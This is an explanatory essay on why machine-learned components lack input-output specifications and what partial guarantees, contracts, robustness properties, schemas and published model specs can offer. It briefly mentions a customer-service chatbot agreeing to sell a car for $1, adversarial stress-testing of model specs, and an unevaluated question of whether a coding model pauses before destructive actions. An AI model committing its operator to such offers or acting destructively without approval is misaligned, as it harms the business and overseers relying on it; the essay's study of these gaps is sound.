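# Specifying machine-learned components: why input-output guarantees are hard to state and what could replace them

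## What a specification does in a system built from parts

Engineers can build large systems from components because each component comes with a specification, a statement of what the component must do that is precise enough to judge whether a given behaviour complies. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the code that feeds it and reads its output. Examples are the image detector in a car and a language model that books flights. Learned components rarely have such a specification, so it is hard to work out what will happen when engineers connect them to other parts.

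Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems*, found this problem in Rasa, an open-source dialogue system that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. They argue that because learned models are stochastic, nobody can guarantee what output such a component will give for a specific input, which makes the system's "interaction semantics" harder to formulate than those of traditional software. For the point about stochasticity they cite a column, *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, but its authors, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), trace the problem to missing specifications instead. The difference matters because even if a trained classifier always returns the same label for the same photograph, its users have no guarantee about the label a new photograph will get.

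### Relations and messages

The simplest specification is a relation between inputs and outputs. Let P be the set of permitted inputs and R the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x. A component f meets the specification if (x, f(x)) ∈ R for every x in P, and an input-output guarantee is the promise that it does. For a sorting routine, P contains all finite lists of numbers, and R pairs each list with its entries in ascending order. For a route planner, R might pair each request with any route no more than a tenth longer than the shortest, so that many outputs are acceptable. If a component can give different outputs for the same input, all of them must be acceptable. A single unacceptable output on a permitted input is enough to break the guarantee.

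Many components exchange messages over time rather than just turning one input into one output. An engineer then needs an interaction semantics, a precise account of what exchanging messages means and what it implies for the whole system. In *Interaction Semantics for Components of Distributed Systems*, Talcott developed one for actors, which are independent program units that communicate only by messages. She defines a component's semantics as the set of message sequences it can take part in. Reich (2020), in *A theory of interaction semantics*, starts from information theory. He argues that transmission only reproduces a distinguishable state at the receiver, and that a message gets its meaning from what the receiver then does with it.

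Reich also gives an exact test for when the properties of parts determine those of the whole. A property is "homogeneous" if its value for the whole is a function of its values for the parts, and "emergent" otherwise. When a coil and a capacitor form an oscillating circuit, the circuit's mass is the sum of their masses, but its resonance frequency is emergent, since neither part has one. An engineer who composes components, joining them so that the output of one becomes input to another, would like "meets its specification" to be homogeneous, as mass is.

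### Contracts

Few components work in every environment, so most specifications state conditions under which their guarantees hold. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, illustrates this with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy. In software, the client's obligations become a routine's precondition and the courier's become its postcondition. If a program calls the routine while the precondition is false, the postcondition need not hold.

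Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, put this idea into a general form for industries such as aerospace and car-making, where manufacturers buy whole subsystems from suppliers. They begin with the set of all conceivable behaviours, a behaviour being a full history of the values of the system's variables. A component M is the set of behaviours that it can display. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption about the surroundings and G the guarantee. M satisfies the contract when

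M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

with ¬A standing for everything outside A. Each behaviour of the component must therefore lie in G or outside A. The input-output relation is a special case: let the behaviours be pairs (x, y), let A contain the pairs whose x is permitted, and let G be R.

If a component's surroundings never meet the assumption A, the component satisfies the contract whatever it does, so the contract is only as useful as the evidence that A holds. Behaviours outside A never count against a component, so replacing the guarantee G with G ∪ ¬A doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. Benveniste and colleagues call the result the canonical form, and the formulas below apply to contracts in that form.

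The same definition is used today for language-model agents, which act in several steps by calling external tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. When a refund goes wrong, separating the two helps an investigator tell whether the service supplied invalid data or the agent exceeded its limit.

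Two components joined together can display only the behaviours that both allow, M₁ ∩ M₂. Benveniste and colleagues define the contract of the pair as

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G = G₁ ∩ G₂.

The combined guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The combined assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂, which would require the surroundings to suit both components, because each component is part of the other's surroundings and may already supply some of what the other needs. The second term accounts for this by dropping any demand about behaviours that the two guarantees rule out.

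Suppose a voltage regulator assumes a battery voltage of 9 to 14 volts and guarantees an output of 4.8 to 5.2 volts. It powers a temperature sensor downstream, which assumes a supply of 4.5 to 5.5 volts and guarantees readings accurate to within one degree. The regulator's guarantee implies, or "discharges", the sensor's assumption, so a user of the pair only has to keep the battery between 9 and 14 volts. If the battery falls to 7 volts, the readings may be wrong even though neither component has broken its contract. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a software tool that automates the discharging of assumptions, using the guarantees of upstream components to simplify the assumptions of downstream ones.

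Discharging assumptions can fail when the reasoning is circular. For example, two components may supply each other's inputs, with each guaranteeing good data only if it receives good data. If both signals are bad from the start, neither contract is violated, because both assumptions are false. Incer and colleagues' tool excludes such loops by rejecting any composition of two components that drive each other's inputs if the assumptions of both depend on those inputs.

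The central theorem is that if M₁ and M₂ each satisfy their own contracts, the joined system satisfies the composite contract. In canonical form, satisfaction means M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂. Contract satisfaction is therefore homogeneous in Reich's sense.

Engineers also need to know when they can replace one component with another. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, so that it assumes less and guarantees more. A courier who accepts parcels of 10 kilograms and delivers within three hours offers a refinement of the Paris contract. Every component that satisfies the refinement also satisfies the original contract, and refining one contract in a composition refines the composite. Meyer applies the same rule to subcontractors, so a replacement routine may only weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition.

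*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes a company that splits the contract C for a whole product into C₁ and C₂, whose composition refines C. The company builds the first part itself, sends C₂ to a supplier, and knows before either part exists that the two will work together. If one part already exists, an operation called the quotient derives the missing part's contract from the contract for the whole, (A, G), and the existing part's contract, (A₁, G₁). The missing part may assume A and G₁, and must deliver both G and A₁, which the existing part needs.

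### A tax return in three parts

Kästner and colleagues use a program that prepares tax returns as an example of an ordinary system in which all this works. One component computes a person's adjusted gross income, the income that counts for tax purposes. Another computes deductions, some of which depend on the income bracket, and a third writes the text of the return. The types are easy to state. The first two components produce whole numbers, and the third turns two whole numbers into text. Types alone would allow a program that returns zero for everyone. The components are usable because tax law determines which number is right.

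Here d is the taxpayer's data, i is the income, u is the deductions and t is the finished return. The law defines a relation for each component: R₁ between d and i, R₂ between d, i and u, and R₃ between i, u and t. If each component satisfies its relation, t is the correct return for d, and we can deduce this before running the assembled program. The programmer of the deductions component has to know R₁, because it specifies what i means, but can ignore the code that computes i. If a colleague rewrites that code, the deductions component does not need to change as long as the new version satisfies R₁.

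Specifications also determine which component is at fault. Suppose someone's adjusted gross income is legally 50,000, but the first component returns 52,000, which falls into a higher bracket with a smaller deduction. The second component correctly applies the rule for 52,000, and the third correctly prints the income and the deduction. Both figures on the return are wrong, but only the first component has violated its specified relation, because each component is judged on the input it actually received. Meyer applies the same rule to routines, so a false precondition is a bug in the calling program, and a false postcondition after a proper call is a bug in the routine.

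The remaining benefit concerns repairs. Kästner and colleagues hold that a fix which makes one component correct should never make the system less correct. This is strictly true if the other components already meet their specifications. If they do not, two errors may have been cancelling out. For example, a deductions component that wrongly subtracts 2,000 from the income before looking up the bracket would hide the error above, and repairing only the income component would then make some correct deductions wrong. Kästner and colleagues say that the repair has exposed an existing bug in this case, and that the specification shows where it is. The number of correct returns may therefore fall temporarily, but each repaired component continues to meet its specification, and the whole program is correct once every component does.

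### How much of this ordinary software has

Few specifications are as explicit as tax law. Kästner and colleagues concede that working engineers almost never see the formal specifications in computer-science textbooks. Most specifications are informal text, such as a software library's documentation, and many leave out side effects or the use of memory and time. Some exist only in people's heads. Kästner and colleagues think the method still works because engineers could in principle write down a specification on demand, and can use that shared understanding to assign blame or renegotiate what a component should do.

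*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026), a keynote address on software assurance, collects cases in which this understanding was missing. In the 1990s, developers built a system from components that had been designed for reuse and documented in good faith, then found that several of them were each designed to control the program's main loop. A chemical plant had a rule that after a fault the computer should leave all "controlled variables" unchanged. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant the valve settings, and the reactor overheated. Downstream users of software that measures semiconductor wafers had noticed a bug and compensated for it, so fixing the bug made their results wrong in the other direction. This is the same cancelling error as in the tax example, except that no document recorded what the users had come to rely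 on.

Some pairs of components are hard to specify together even when each is simple. Kästner and colleagues describe two add-ons for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiling face. If the second runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. The add-ons could not be used together if both required an untouched blog post, but if each allowed for arbitrary earlier changes, it could guarantee nothing useful about the author's text. Meyer points out a related problem in programs that run in parallel, where one caller may check that a queue has room and another may fill it before the first caller's request arrives.

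For these reasons Kästner and colleagues treat the difference between ordinary software and learned components as one of degree. Shaw agrees that real specifications are incomplete and change over time, but holds that the statistical basis of language models is different in kind from the uncertainty engineers already knew, such as variation in physical parts. The two positions are compatible. How much of a component's intended behaviour has been written down is a matter of degree, and ordinary software is often poorly specified. Whether a component could meet a complete specification on every permitted input is a separate question. A wrong tax return means the tax program has a bug, whereas the developer of a learned model expects some wrong outputs and, Kästner and colleagues note, may be happy with 30% right answers on a hard task. That figure is measured over a sample of inputs, so it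 cannot replace R in the reasoning about the tax program.

Shaw proposes recording what people know about a component, even if it is less than a full specification. Her "credentials" are lists of entries, each with an attribute, a value, a degree of credibility and a source. One entry might record a requirement that responses arrive within 10 milliseconds 90% of the time, and another a benchmark measurement of 8 ± 2 milliseconds, with high credibility. Shaw gives no rule for deriving a system's credentials from those of its parts.

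Other researchers have sought weaker guarantees that still compose. Some require the error of a perception component, which estimates the state of the world from sensor data, to stay within what the rest of the system can tolerate. Others bound the probability that several components fail together, or attach probabilities to contracts, as *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) did for components in general. For language models, some programming languages use types to restrict what a program may do with a model's output, and some protocols restrict the order of actions but not individual outputs.

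## Why there is often no rule that says which output is correct

Tax law determines the right number for every taxpayer, so the tax program was easy to specify. Engineers usually turn to machine learning when they have no comparable rules to work from. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a program that writes captions for photographs, built for a research competition. The organisers supplied photographs with good captions, such as "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", but no rule for telling a good caption from a bad one, and human judges rated the results. According to Kästner and colleagues, developers use machine learning here because they lack a specification. Training finds a way to imitate the examples without anyone having to write down what makes them good.

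The set of permitted inputs P is easy to state in this case, since it contains every photograph. But nobody can write down the relation R, which would pair each photograph with its acceptable captions. Making the program always give the same caption f(x) for the same photograph x would not help, because we would still have no way to tell whether (x, f(x)) belongs to R.

### Disagreement, unwritable criteria and tolerated errors

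An engineer who complains that a component has no specification may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes people disagree about a single output. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, show what this does to the usual measure of quality for a neural network, the kind of learned model behind most image detectors. They assume a function g that gives the correct label for every input, and a probability O(x) that input x occurs in use. The error of a network N is then

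error(N) = Σₓ O(x) · [N(x) ≠ g(x)],

where the bracket equals 1 if the network's label differs from the correct one and 0 otherwise. If people label the same input differently, no single g exists. Suppose seven of ten annotators label a man pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" and three label him "cyclist". Whichever label the component returns, at least three of the ten will count it as an error. The lowest error that any classifier could reach is known as the Bayes error. Bensalem and colleagues note that training cannot reduce it, although better data collection can.

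Detailed written rules can sometimes settle this kind of disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes labelling rules for harmful conversations, with one long document per category. The document on harassment runs to more than 300 lines, and each rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise stay undecided. A language model reads the whole document before labelling each conversation, so that the label depends on the written rules rather than the annotator's prior opinions. This settles which label counts as correct, but it is still an open question whether the rules capture what people mean by harassment.

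In other cases people agree about nearly every example but cannot state the criterion they are applying. Most of us can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) tried to define the word in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from aircraft, car and rail companies. Merriam-Webster has "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human". Each step introduces another term that needs defining. Every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, as Delseny and colleagues admit. It is worse for learned components because the data they receive is so far removed from the concept. Dictionaries don't define words in terms of pixels, but R would have to pair arrays of pixel values with verdicts.

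A partial definition can still be useful. Rahimi (2019) proposes writing out the concepts of a domain and using them to find gaps in a dataset (*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*). Barzamini reports building such an outline for "pedestrian" (*A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian, in ML-based software*). Wheelchairs were missing from one dataset, and a detector trained on a version that included them was more accurate. Another option is to specify the whole system instead of the component. Seshia (2021) asks how anyone would specify "a car" and advises starting with the whole vehicle, since engineers can write down its minimum distance from obstacles (*Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*).

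Some tasks also have a clear criterion that no component meets every time. A photographed house number either is 47 or is not, but developers expect some wrong readings. Bensalem and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes treat conventional safety software as possibly perfect, but that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to assume the same of them.

In such cases, a customer can specify only an error rate. If g exists, error(N) is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, and the customer can set a precise limit on it, such as 1%. A component that meets this requirement may still return a wrong answer for any particular input, and the figure holds only while inputs keep arriving with the frequencies O(x).

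### Properties that can be written down

When nobody can write R, engineers can often write down some of its consequences. If every acceptable component must have a certain property, checking for that property can prove that a component is wrong somewhere, but not that it is right.

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it for a classifier f and a given input x as

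∀x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, for example the largest change in any pixel's brightness, and ε is a small number. If engineers prove this for a photograph of a stop sign, no alteration of up to ε per pixel can change the label. The property became important because even very accurate networks could change their decision after alterations too small for a person to see (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

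The formula only compares two outputs of the same classifier and does not include R. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every photograph is locally robust at every x, for every ε. If a detector misses the pedestrian in x, local robustness guarantees that it also misses her in every photograph close to x.

A classifier can have this property at every x only if it gives all photographs the same label, because a long enough series of changes, each no larger than ε, leads from any photograph to any other. But the label has to change somewhere between a picture of a pedestrian and a picture of an empty road. Some researchers therefore use what Cordeiro and colleagues call confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change for inputs close to the boundary between two labels.

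Engineers can specify correct outputs by starting from labelled examples. If the right label for x is known to be y, the requirement becomes f(x′) = y for every x′ near x. Alberti and colleagues give a specification that applies this requirement to each example in a file. This assumes that x was labelled correctly and that no small change alters the right answer. It also covers only inputs very close to the examples. In an example that Cordeiro and colleagues give for images of handwritten digits, each pixel may vary by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along its edges by far more than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover the moved digit, although anyone would read it the same way.

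Seshia's "semantic robustness" deals with larger changes to the image. The engineer describes a scene by features such as the position of a car, varies those features slightly, and uses graphics software to turn each version into an image. Similar scenes must produce similar outputs, however much the pixels differ. This requirement is closer to what drivers care about, but it still compares outputs with one another rather than with a correct answer.

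Monotonicity, another property on Seshia's list, has the same limitation. For a component that scores loan applications, a bank might require that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else is equal:

income(x) ≤ income(x′), all else equal ⟹ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If this rule is sound and the component breaks it, at least one of the two scores must be wrong. But a component that gives every applicant a score of 50 satisfies the rule, and so does one that adds 20 undeserved points to every score.

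Kästner and colleagues name fairness as something that developers can state formally even for a component with no other specification. One common version requires the probability of a given decision to be the same in two groups a and b:

P(f(x) = approve | group a) = P(f(x) = approve | group b).

A bank that refuses everyone meets this condition, as does one that approves 40% of each group by lottery. The condition applies to a population, so no single decision can violate it, and it can't determine whether a particular applicant should have got the loan. Individual fairness, which Seshia describes as mapping similar inputs to similar outputs, does apply to single applicants, but it is local robustness with a different measure of distance.

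### An invoice that satisfies the schema

Developers who build on language models most often use a different partial property, the output schema. A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the kind of value each may hold. Suppose a learned component reads invoices and passes the result to a payment program. The schema requires an invoice number, a list of items, and three amounts (the net sum, the tax and the total), each a non-negative number with two decimals.

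An invoice arrives for 12 lamps at €40, 3 chairs at €150 and delivery at €20. The net sum is €950, tax at 20% is €190, and the total is €1,140. The component swaps two digits and returns a total of 1410.00. The output satisfies the schema because every field is present and every value has the right form, but the company pays €270 too much.

The developer can add a rule that the total must equal the net sum plus the tax, which catches this error because 950 + 190 is not 1,410. But if the supplier has also attached an earlier quotation for only 10 lamps, the component might read that page instead and return a net sum of 870.00, tax of 174.00 and a total of 1044.00. The form and arithmetic are correct, but the company still owes €1,140. A rule that checks only the output cannot catch this mistake, so someone has to compare the output with the invoice.

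In terms of contracts, the payment program assumes that the total is the amount owed, but the component guarantees only that it is a well-formed number. Programming languages that attach types to model calls enforce the same kind of condition as the schema, so they don't guarantee a correct value either. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, likewise find that a schema mostly captures the syntax of an output rather than its meaning.

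The invoice example involves tolerated error, because there is a right total and a clerk could find it in seconds. If people checked a caption program's output the same way, they would disagree about which captions were correct.

### Where the specifications for verified networks come from

Research on neural network verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas testing covers only a sample. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual definition. A specification is a pair (Φ, Ψ) of an input condition and an output condition, and the task is to decide whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for the network N on every x that satisfies Φ. This is more restrictive than the relation R because Ψ applies to the output alone, so one specification imposes the same condition on every output in its region. If the right answer varies between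 inputs, someone has to supply a separate pair for each region with its own answer.

Engineers can write rules about which outputs are correct for some networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, in which a network advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. Its five inputs are measurements such as distance, angle and speed, and its output is one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for the network. One is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could write this because every input has a name and a physical meaning. Even so, the rule excludes only one piece of advice and does not determine which of the other four is right.

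Alberti and colleagues write that for images and text a specification of the intended function is "often impractical—if not impossible", and that this is why research has centred on local robustness, which can be stated for any classifier. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should also cover the inputs the network will meet in operation. Usually nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that designers want to know about all the relevant regions, while most tools examine one at a time.

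Specifications can also come from two less common sources. The first is another network. Alberti and colleagues show how to require that the outputs of two networks differ by at most 0.125 on every valid input. A developer could use this requirement when replacing a large network with a smaller one, though the smaller network would inherit the original's errors. The second source is a learned summary of the input. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), designers write safety and performance conditions by hand over a few learned dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. These conditions are short enough to write and read, but their meaning depends on how faithfully the learned dimensions represent real driving scenes.

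Much of the recent work concerns the language in which people write these properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in a common format called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the robustness formula, which is one line of mathematics, took a couple of thousand lines in that format for a small image. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first version lacked a precise syntax and semantics, and supplies both. Two tools that read the same file should now agree on what it means, but somebody still has to know which properties to put in it.

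The lack of a specification also limits the approach named in the subtitle of *Spec2Weights* (2026), certifying networks that a language model writes from a specification. That approach makes sense for something like ACAS Xu, but it doesn't help with detecting pedestrians, because there is no specification to start from.

### Statement and solution specifications

People instruct language models in ordinary prose, and a prompt looks like a specification. Stoica and colleagues separate two jobs that a specification has to do. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification lets someone check whether a given output accomplishes it. Roughly, the first defines R, and the second is a practical test for whether a pair belongs to R.

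Stoica and colleagues give "solve x³ − x = 0" as a clear case. The equation both states the task and provides a way to check the answer. Substituting −1, 0 or 1 makes the left side zero, and a cubic equation has at most three solutions, so the list is complete. The question "What is the longest river in the world?" also states the task clearly, but it provides no way to check the answer, so a person who needs to ask may well accept "Mississippi". "Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style" neither states clearly what is wanted nor provides a way to check the result. Stoica and colleagues call it inherently ambiguous, as the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one.

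Most prompts fall in between, with an ambiguity that the user could remove. For example, a user who wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, asks how long it takes to go from Venice to Paris, and the model gives the flying time from Italy to France. Adding the states and the means of transport makes the question clear, but it doesn't provide a way to check the new answer.

Stoica and colleagues propose finding such ambiguities by having a model produce several answers and comparing them. If the request is to count the word "The" in a file, some of the resulting programs will also count "the" and some will not, and showing the user this difference prompts them to decide which they want. The test can wrongly flag a clear question as ambiguous when it has more than one correct answer, such as two equally fast routes. A model can also ask a clarifying question or state its assumptions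 in the answer ("the flying time between Venice, Italy and Paris, France"). Where a profession has fixed conventions, as the military has for times of day, the prompt can use them. Otherwise the user can write as if for a stranger who shares none of the context.

To check answers, they suggest having a model supply a proof along with a program, or having software run the program in an isolated copy of the system and inspect the result. Users or models can also add postconditions. For example, a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot once agreed to sell a late-model car for $1, and a minimum-price rule would have blocked the offer. Such a rule is a partial property like those above, since it would still allow a $20,000 offer for a car worth $30,000.

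These are proposals, not experiments. Stoica and colleagues concede that a model may fail to follow even an unambiguous prompt. They also distinguish ambiguity from randomness. The standard mathematical model of a queue is random, but its specification is unambiguous, and engineers check it with statistics.

### What prompts leave out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a developer's prompt omits a requirement. Their example is a travel adviser whose prompt sets a friendly tone and forbids bookings, but does not cover visas. The model may or may not remind a traveller that she needs a visa, and either behaviour complies with the prompt.

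The team, which includes Kästner, collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's requirements, and used scripts and language models to check the outputs against all 20. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, however, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This was more common for requirements about format (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning about the weather.

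Models sometimes stopped meeting unstated requirements after an update. OpenAI's GPT-4o became 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" between its May 2024 and August versions. A developer who tested an application on the May version would have seen skimmable outputs even though the prompt did not require them. Across all the updates, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Shaw found the same hazard in the wafer software, whose users had come to rely on undocumented behaviour.

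Stating every requirement did not solve the problem. As the researchers added requirements to a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%, partly because models struggled to follow so many at once. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may handle long lists better. Requirements can also conflict, which a better model cannot fix. Yang and colleagues achieved an average gain of 4.8% using software that adjusts a prompt by testing it against the requirements. One variant shortens prompts by 43% by omitting whatever the model already does without being asked. The shorter prompts again depend on the model's default behaviour, so the researchers recommend monitoring unstated requirements as well as stated ones.

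### Published behaviour documents

The most ambitious written specifications for language models come from their developers. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution each describe at length how the company's models should behave. *Claude's constitution* (2026) distinguishes two ways of guiding a model, clear rules and cultivated judgment, and says that rules offer more transparency in advance. The choice matters for anyone using the document as a specification, because an outsider can check whether a model followed a rule more easily than whether it used good judgment.

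*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts derived from such documents. At a minimum, it expected a company's model to satisfy the company's own document when judged by one of that company's models. Anthropic's models did so in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

Some of the failures came from faults in the text of OpenAI's document, which required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm but also to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR. Like the dictionary definition of "pedestrian", the clause excludes a case that its writers would surely have wanted to include.

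Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such faults by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Three language models then judged the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority vote, they found that all five models broke the spec on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models had disagreed strongly with one another. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules probably contradict each other. If they do, R contains no acceptable y for that input x, and no component could comply.

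That inference depends on the judges, who agreed only moderately. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of their disagreement came from reading the document's principles differently, so writing the criterion down had shifted the disagreement from the answers to the meaning of the text.

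OpenAI's own evaluation supports the same conclusion. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, and gave the grading model a short note for each prompt explaining what counts as compliance. They write that the Model Spec is "theoretically" sufficient without these notes, but that the notes made grading more accurate. In one prompt, a developer limits the assistant to one haiku per response, and the user asks for three. According to the note, only a single haiku complies.

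Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* also found improvement in long adversarial conversations based on 205 statements from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's. Violations fell from 15.0% to 2.0% between two versions of Claude Sonnet, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

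Both evaluations support the conclusion that newer models follow these documents better, but the percentages are hard to apply to other settings. Adversarial conversations turned up fewer violations than OpenAI's simple everyday prompts, presumably because the two evaluations count differently. Guo and Wolfe treat any score below 6 out of 7 as non-compliant, and they warn readers not to take the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures don't account for how important a clause is or how often it matters in real use. Coverage also has gaps. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex discusses avoiding destructive actions on data but does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

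### Whether the data is already the specification

Some engineers would say that a learned component's training data is its specification. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Delseny and colleagues defend the idea, arguing that labelled photographs can convey what "pedestrian" means when a written definition cannot, and that data may sometimes be the only way to state the intended function. They conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and must meet the same standards as the rest of it, including correctness, consistency and completeness.

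A labelled example fixes the right answer for one input, and people can often label what they cannot define, as the pedestrian problem shows. But examples don't determine the right answer for any other input. A program that stores the training photographs with their labels, and answers "no pedestrian" to everything else, agrees perfectly with the data. To rule it out, we need to state how the examples extend to new photographs. If we let the training procedure decide, the trained model can never be wrong, because whatever it outputs is correct by definition. Cordeiro and colleagues make a similar point about robustness, which a network cannot learn from data alone because it is a requirement on inputs that are not in the dataset.

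A better version of the claim is statistical. The examples, the instructions to the people who labelled them and an input distribution together define a test. The tester draws new inputs from the same distribution, has people label them in the same way, and requires the component to agree with at least, say, 99% of the labels. This counts as a specification because someone can judge whether a component meets it. But it is again a limit on the error rate, and it requires the developer to know the input distribution.

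Practitioners find it hard to specify the data a learned component needs. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work on learned components for critical systems, mostly in cars and telecommunications. Six described a lack of requirements for the variety of the data or of criteria for its completeness. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another requirement was that images contain a road, but it didn't specify what kind. Five interviewees said that the safety standards in their companies gave no suitable guidance. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, includes guidance on handling random hardware faults but has no counterpart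 for software. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these complaints are.

The same people had trouble specifying run-time monitors, the ordinary code that checks a component while the system runs. A monitor has to compare the output with something, and without R the obvious candidate is the model's own confidence score. Five interviewees struggled to define suitable measures and were unsure how confidence relates to correct behaviour. One objected that relying on a monitor moves responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

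A company could answer some of these questions by counting, for example what share of journeys take place in rain. Others concern conditions that nobody has yet recorded or thought to list. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

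## Where randomness enters and what it does to a guarantee

A typical image detector computes a fixed function of the photograph, because engineers usually freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they install it. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a photograph today, it will miss her in the same photograph tomorrow. Pai (2025) concludes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a frozen model's errors are systematic. Randomness therefore doesn't explain why such a detector lacks a guarantee, though people often blame it, as Cao and colleagues do when they point to the stochastic nature of learned models. Missing rules and unknown input distributions would make a component hard to specify even if it never behaved randomly.

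Other learned components do vary, and the kind of variation affects what an engineer can guarantee. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if people can also reason about those outputs with probability theory. Rolling a fair die is stochastic, but a supplier changing a product without notice is merely non-deterministic, because the customer has no sound basis for giving it a probability. If a component is stochastic, an engineer can promise a result with a stated probability. If it is merely non-deterministic, the promise has to hold for every possible outcome, or the engineer has to remove the variation.

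### Random seeds in training

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, a number that fixes the sequence a pseudo-random number generator produces. D'Amour and Heller's team at Google trained fifty image classifiers with the same code and data but different seeds (*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, 2021). All fifty scored practically the same on the standard test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged photographs, their scores varied orders of magnitude more. The seed also affected how well models for detecting eye disease worked with a new type of camera, and how well models for skin conditions worked on different types of skin.

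D'Amour and Heller call this underspecification, a gap between what practitioners require of a model and what the training procedure enforces. Their procedure enforced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Many different functions have that accuracy, and the random seed determined which one training produced.

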